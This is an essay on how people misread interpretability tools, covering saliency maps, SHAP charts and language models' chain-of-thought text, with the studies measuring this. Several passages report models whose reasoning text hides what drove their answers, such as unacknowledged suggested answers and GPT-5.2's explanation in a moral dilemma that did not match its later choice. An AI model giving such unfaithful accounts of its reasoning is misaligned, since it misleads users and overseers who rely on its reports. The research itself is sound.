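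Some developers have treated sensible-looking gradient maps as verification. *“KAIZEN” method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis* cites the warning by DeGrave and colleagues that testing on outside data isn't enough, but uses gradient maps to verify the interpretability of its own models. The maps for one model marked hazy patches and nodules in the lungs of patients with COVID-19, which a doctor would find reassuring. But they marked the same kinds of abnormalities in patients with other types of pneumonia, so they don't explain how the model distinguished COVID-19 from those other types.

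Others have trained networks to produce the maps that people expect. In *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022) found that blurring a photograph of a man and a fish moved the Grad-CAM map for "fish" from the fish to the man. They acknowledge that this map shows what was important to the network in the blurred picture, but object that it doesn't match people's expectations. They therefore trained a new network whose maps for blurred pictures resemble the original network's maps for sharp ones, and call this resemblance faithfulness. People rated the new maps as more truthful. The training may also have changed the evidence the network uses, but neither the resemblance nor the ratings can show whether it did.

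### Why published cases can't give a failure rate

The horse tag and X-ray marker cases show that a classifier can score well while relying on something irrelevant, and that a map sometimes helps people discover this. They don't show how common such faults are or how often maps expose them.

Published cases are also a biased sample. A map that reveals a copyright tag usually makes a more memorable paper than one that reveals nothing. Suppose that 100 teams inspect maps of their own classifiers, 40 of which have a serious shortcut. If 10 of those 40 teams find the shortcut and the other 30 conclude from their maps that nothing is wrong, there may be 10 published successes. The 30 failures will be missing from the literature because those teams don't know about them. The aeroplane padding went unnoticed in this way until the researchers examined the maps again with SpRAy.

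### Data scientists and interpretability tools

Researchers can avoid part of this bias by watching people use explanations on a model with known faults, because they then see which faults people miss as well as which they find. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) did this in *Interpreting Interpretability*. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems they commonly faced, then built six such problems into a task for data scientists that used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For example, they changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average. This imitates a common way of filling in missing values, and it made the model's predictions jump at that age.

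Eleven data scientists from the company did the task with one of two tools. One displayed a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. The other calculated SHAP scores for a model made of decision trees. The researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion about a problem as noticing it, but participants noticed only 2.5 of the six problems on average. Four of the 11 noticed the problem with age, and one noticed that the data listed the same type of employer under three names. Even so, the participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

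One participant saw the jump at age 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and tools. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names in the charts so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable than those who saw the correct charts, but they were about as confident in the explanations and about as willing to deploy the model. Across the whole survey, only 18.3% rated the model as not ready for deployment, and another 14.2% were neutral.

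Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe the score shown on charts explaining individual predictions, and 54.6% didn't understand it at all. Some made up reasons for what the charts showed. One person who had seen the correct charts approved of the model for predicting higher incomes for widowed people, reasoning that they were more likely to inherit money. A person might reason that way, but nothing in the charts showed that the model had picked up a pattern caused by inheritance.

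Participants with more machine-learning experience were slightly less confident that the explanations were reasonable, with a correlation of −0.17.

The study gives good evidence that trained people can misread these tools, but it doesn't show that the tools made them worse at finding problems, because no participant worked without one. It also used tabular data and models that weren't neural networks, so the results may not carry over to heat maps of photographs, which have no axes or scores to interpret.

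Other evidence suggests the problem isn't limited to these two tools. Xuan and colleagues cite a study by Collaris and others in which practitioners' expectations of importance scores didn't consistently match the assumptions behind the methods. Unlike the lay people in Xuan's interviews, data scientists can usually check a conclusion before relying on it by rerunning the model on altered data.

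## How people read the reasoning text of language models

Many language models write step-by-step reasoning text, also called chain of thought, before they give an answer. A heat map shows only a location, so its reader has to supply the reasoning, but reasoning text seems to include it. The text uses the first person and contains remarks people make when they think aloud, such as "Hmm" and "Wait, is that right?" Readers can easily assume, without noticing, that it records how the model reached its answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that people naturally anthropomorphize in response to language.

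Some researchers also treat reasoning text as a way to interpret the model. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used reasoning text did this. Among papers on autonomous systems, the figure was 17 of 27.

A model's reasoning text can leave out what determined its answer. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers added a suggested answer to the question. Models usually gave that answer and wrote a justification for it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

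Users of commercial products often see even less. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning text. Their users may see a summary instead, which can leave out still more.

### When a step matters

Barez and colleagues propose testing whether a reasoning step affects the final answer by replacing the step with its opposite. If the answer doesn't change, the step is causally irrelevant to it.

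Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, use deletion instead, and look at the next step rather than the final answer. Suppose a model has received a question q, has written the sentences s₁ to sₜ₋₁, and then writes sₜ. An earlier sentence s꜀ influences sₜ if the model writes something with a different meaning when s꜀ is missing:

M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s꜀) ≉ sₜ

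M stands for the sentence the model writes next, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The method resembles erasing the boat from the photograph and running the classifier again. It can't test the sentence immediately before sₜ, because if that sentence were removed, the model would write it again.

Levy and colleagues argue that readers can't work out the model's process from its reasoning text unless they can tell which steps influence later ones. Being able to tell this may not be sufficient, however.

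### Testing human readers

The researchers collected 30 reasoning texts in which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, two models with public weights, each correctly solved the same 15 primary-school maths problems. They deleted the sentences before a target sentence one at a time and had the model write the target sentence again. Another language model rated how similar the old and new versions were, and the researchers used only pairs with very low or very high ratings. They checked 200 ratings by hand and agreed with all of them.

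They then made 50 multiple-choice questions. Each showed the maths problem, the reasoning text up to a target sentence, and four earlier sentences marked as options. Only one of the four changed the target when deleted. As a hint, participants also saw the beginning of the sentence that the model wrote after the deletion.

The 80 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and those who scored well earned a bonus. On average, participants got 29.0% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Neither a scientific background nor familiarity with reasoning text made a clear difference, and people who spent longer on a question did no better on it.

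Agreement between participants wasn't a reliable sign of accuracy either. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right on only 10 of the 25 (40%). The paper's abstract gives 42%, but the introduction and results give 40%, and no whole number of questions out of 25 comes to 42%.

The overall average combines two very different scores. Participants scored 37.8% on text from DeepSeek-R1, which is better than chance, and 20.9% on text from Qwen3, which is worse than chance. Levy and colleagues take this as evidence that the gap exists for different models. But there were only about 25 questions per model, so a few unusual questions could have changed either score substantially.

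### The sprint problem

One question asks how many metres James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. After six sentences, the model writes the target sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters." The table shows the four options.

| Option | Earlier sentence | Does deleting it change the target? |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?" | No |
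| B | Restates the numbers in the problem, including the 60 metres | No |
| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." | Yes |
| D | "First, let's understand the components here." | No |

Option B contains a fact that the target repeats, which makes it look like the natural choice. The problem also contains that fact, so the model can still produce the target without B. Option C has no information about sprints, but without it the model starts its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find".

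A reader who chose B would be wrong about the effect of deletion, but might still be right about where the number came from. In the original run, the model could have taken the number from sentence B, the problem, or both.

Other questions also depend more on how the text flows than on the arithmetic. In a problem about the price of 16 glasses, the model calculates a total of $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" This sentence depended on the opening words, "Okay, let's see." When the researchers deleted those words, the model went on to state the total cost instead. At least half of the participants thought the sentence depended on an earlier calculation of the discounted price.

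People may learn little about a model's calculation even when they correctly identify which sentence influenced a later one. In a problem about a dance class, participants correctly saw that "Let me calculate 25% of 16" influenced the target sentence, "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." But without the first sentence, the model began the same calculation with 0.25 instead of a quarter.

The study is good evidence that people can't tell which sentences affect what a model writes next. It is weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model solves the problem, because deleting a sentence can change the wording or order of a solution without changing the method.

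### Problems with deleting steps

As with images, removing one part at a time can hide the influence of parts that duplicate each other. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), changing or removing a single step rarely stopped the model from reaching the correct answer, because it could recover the answer from other steps.

*From Plausible to Actionable* points out that a model can give different outputs for the same input, so a single run is poor evidence about faithfulness. Levy and colleagues avoided this problem by having the models always choose the most probable next word or word fragment. This makes the effect of a deletion clear, but models in everyday use usually choose with some randomness, so a deletion might affect them differently.

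A deeper problem is that changing a step may alter the dependencies that researchers are trying to measure. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, found this when they studied how the model GPT-OSS-20B adds three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, its reasoning contains these steps:

1. 111 + 400 = 511
2. 511 + 30 = 541
3. 541 + 5 = 546

The researchers changed one digit, for example turning the 511 in the second step into 611. A model that relied on this number should then write 641. The model did so only 21.1% of the time for this kind of step, which suggests that it mostly ignored the number.

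They then repeated the test while controlling the model's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each earlier part of the text. When they forced the model to use attention patterns from ordinary, unaltered problems, it followed the changed number 73.3% of the time. With patterns from other altered problems, that fell to 14.7%, so controlling the weights doesn't by itself explain the increase. The model seems to rely on the earlier number in normal use, but much less when that number is wrong.

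This result applies only indirectly to the study by Levy and colleagues, because a wrong digit creates an error that the model can detect and work around, and a missing sentence may not. Fixing the attention patterns is also an intervention, so 73.3% isn't necessarily the model's normal rate of reliance. Still, the experiment shows that the test itself can make a step seem unimportant.

*ReasoningFlow* (2026) used a different method and also found a gap between what the text suggests and what the model does. It maps how the sentences in a reasoning text relate to each other as language, such as which sentence follows from which, and compares these relations with the measured effect of blocking the model's attention to earlier sentences. The measured effects predicted the relations better than chance, but not significantly better than assuming that each sentence depends on the ones closest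 to it. Part of the mismatch may be noise, because such measurements become less reliable when sentences are far apart.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

Hong and Roth (2026) used forward simulation to test explanations of this kind in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Participants saw a question with GPT-4's answer, then guessed its answer to an altered version. For example, "Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?" They later made the predictions again with GPT-4's own explanation of its answer to the original question, which was either step-by-step reasoning or a justification written after the answer.

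With the explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The accuracy gain was 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which may be due to chance. The explanations always came second, so some of the extra confidence could have come from seeing the question again.

Participants' comments suggest when explanations helped and when they misled. One participant read in an explanation that US schools offer free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, and used this to predict the model's answer about whether students are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations included details that sounded relevant but didn't determine the next answer, and these details led some participants to abandon a correct prediction.

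### Judging whether an answer is right

People often read reasoning text to decide whether to accept an answer they can't check. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave secondary-school graduates difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1. There were five groups of 25 people. Each participant judged eight answers and earned money for correct judgements. Four of the eight answers were wrong, so the table's third column can be calculated from the other two.

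| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning text | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the reasoning text accepted 15 percentage points more of the correct answers but only about 2 points more of the wrong ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. People shown arguments for and against an answer were just as accurate and accepted fewer wrong answers. The groups were small, so modest differences between them are uncertain. These figures support a milder conclusion than the one Palod and colleagues draw, which is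 that reasoning text is persuasive but not informative and makes people accept more answers whether or not they are right.

People also tend to skim reasoning text when they already agree with the answer. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants who agreed with the model were less likely to examine its reasoning, and agreement was the strongest influence on trust even when the reasoning contained a mistake. Participants who missed the mistake trusted the model almost as much as those who saw correct reasoning.

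The format of the text matters too. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats using text from GPT-5. All the final answers were originally correct, and the researchers planted one error in some of the texts. Fifty people looked for errors and said which format they preferred.

| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms in correct text | Planted errors located |
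|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| One of several attempts, chosen by majority vote | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan followed by solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was one of the worst for finding errors, while plain step-by-step reasoning was the best. As with heat maps, people don't necessarily prefer the explanation that helps them most.

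The differences in false alarms are weak evidence, because each person judged only one text per format in this task, and a few answers could account for the differences. The gap in locating errors is larger, but Lim and colleagues planted errors in factual questions for only two of the formats, so the formats weren't all tested on the same problems. The study measured whether people could check the written argument, which is possible even if the argument had no influence on the model's answer.

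### Reasoning text as stored state

If reasoning text isn't a reliable explanation, it still has to do something, because models often answer better when they write it. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, argue that it stores the intermediate state of a computation. A language model produces one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. If Sₖ is the text so far and M(Sₖ) is the next token, then

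Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where ⊕ means adding the token to the end. Nothing else carries new information from one round to the next. The paper compares this to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds, and who can add only one word to a whiteboard each time. The person would write down whatever helps them continue, and someone else could easily misread it.

Intermediate results can be essential without explaining how anyone reached them. The Catalan numbers, a sequence used in counting problems, begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program needs the first five numbers to calculate the sixth:

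1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1 = 42

But the list "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" doesn't show this rule. The program could also add 10 to every number it stores and subtract 10 before using it. The list would then read 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and its ordinary meaning would mislead anyone who didn't know the code.

These examples show only that reasoning text could work like a code. The paper itself acknowledges that training on human language may lead models to store information in a way that matches the language's ordinary meaning. The arithmetic experiment by Kang and colleagues suggests that this happens at least sometimes, because the model often used a written number as that number.

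Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) provide the best support for the stored-state view in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*. They trained copies of the model OLMo-3-7B-Think to predict, from a single reasoning text, how often the original model would repeat its answer and how much removing each part of the question would change that answer. The trained copies made better predictions than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same text without special training. The trained copies did worse without the reasoning text, so it contained useful information that ordinary reading missed.

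That information need not be in a private code. Practice may explain part of the difference, because only the trained copies had learned from examples with known results. People might also improve with practice, as participants in the CoAX study did when they learned from a model's past predictions.

### Reasoning text and deference

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, focus more on how the text affects its readers. They argue that phrases such as "I revise that assumption" make a system seem to think, and so seem able to make decisions for people. People defer to the system when they also believe that it knows more or reasons better than they do. Seeming to think isn't enough by itself, since people don't defer to every person who can think.

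Lack and colleagues therefore want developers to stop asking models to give users reasons for their outputs. They would rather doctors relied on clinical studies of whether a tool improves patients' health, much as doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work.

Their argument is conceptual, with no new experiment. Some of the best recent support comes from Hong and Roth, who found that explanations raised participants' confidence far more than their accuracy. In the study by Palod and colleagues, a one-sided argument for an answer also made participants slightly more likely to accept wrong answers. But neither study tested the central claim, that people attribute a mind or superior knowledge to the model.

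People don't always find reasoning text a clear account of a model's thinking. In a study by Palod and colleagues, participants rated the text and its summaries as the least helpful explanations of how the model reached its answer, even though the text made them more willing to accept correct answers.

### Reasoning text as imperfect evidence

Some researchers argue for a closer connection between the reasoning text and the model's process. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons "like a human would". He also dismissed some earlier criticism because it was about models that are now obsolete. Newer models may well be more reliable, but correct answers alone don't show that the reasoning text accurately describes how the models reached them.

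A more modest view is that the text is incomplete and sometimes wrong, but still contains useful evidence about what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) provide the best support for this view in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. In one kind of case, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted how it would judge a patient who differed in one or two details, both with and without the explanation.

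The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations achieved:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.3, because accuracy rose by 9 of a possible 30 points. The actual gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. The conclusion was the same with reasoning text instead of explanations written for users.

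Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations help predict its behaviour only because they describe sensible criteria that any good model would use. They compared these explanations with ones from other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour, even when the other models were stronger, which suggests that they contain some information specific to the model.

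But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

All the predictors were language models, so these results also don't show that people would benefit as much. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations improved language models' predictions by an average of 15 to 32 percentage points, depending on the predictor and the type of explanation, but improved people's by only 2 points.
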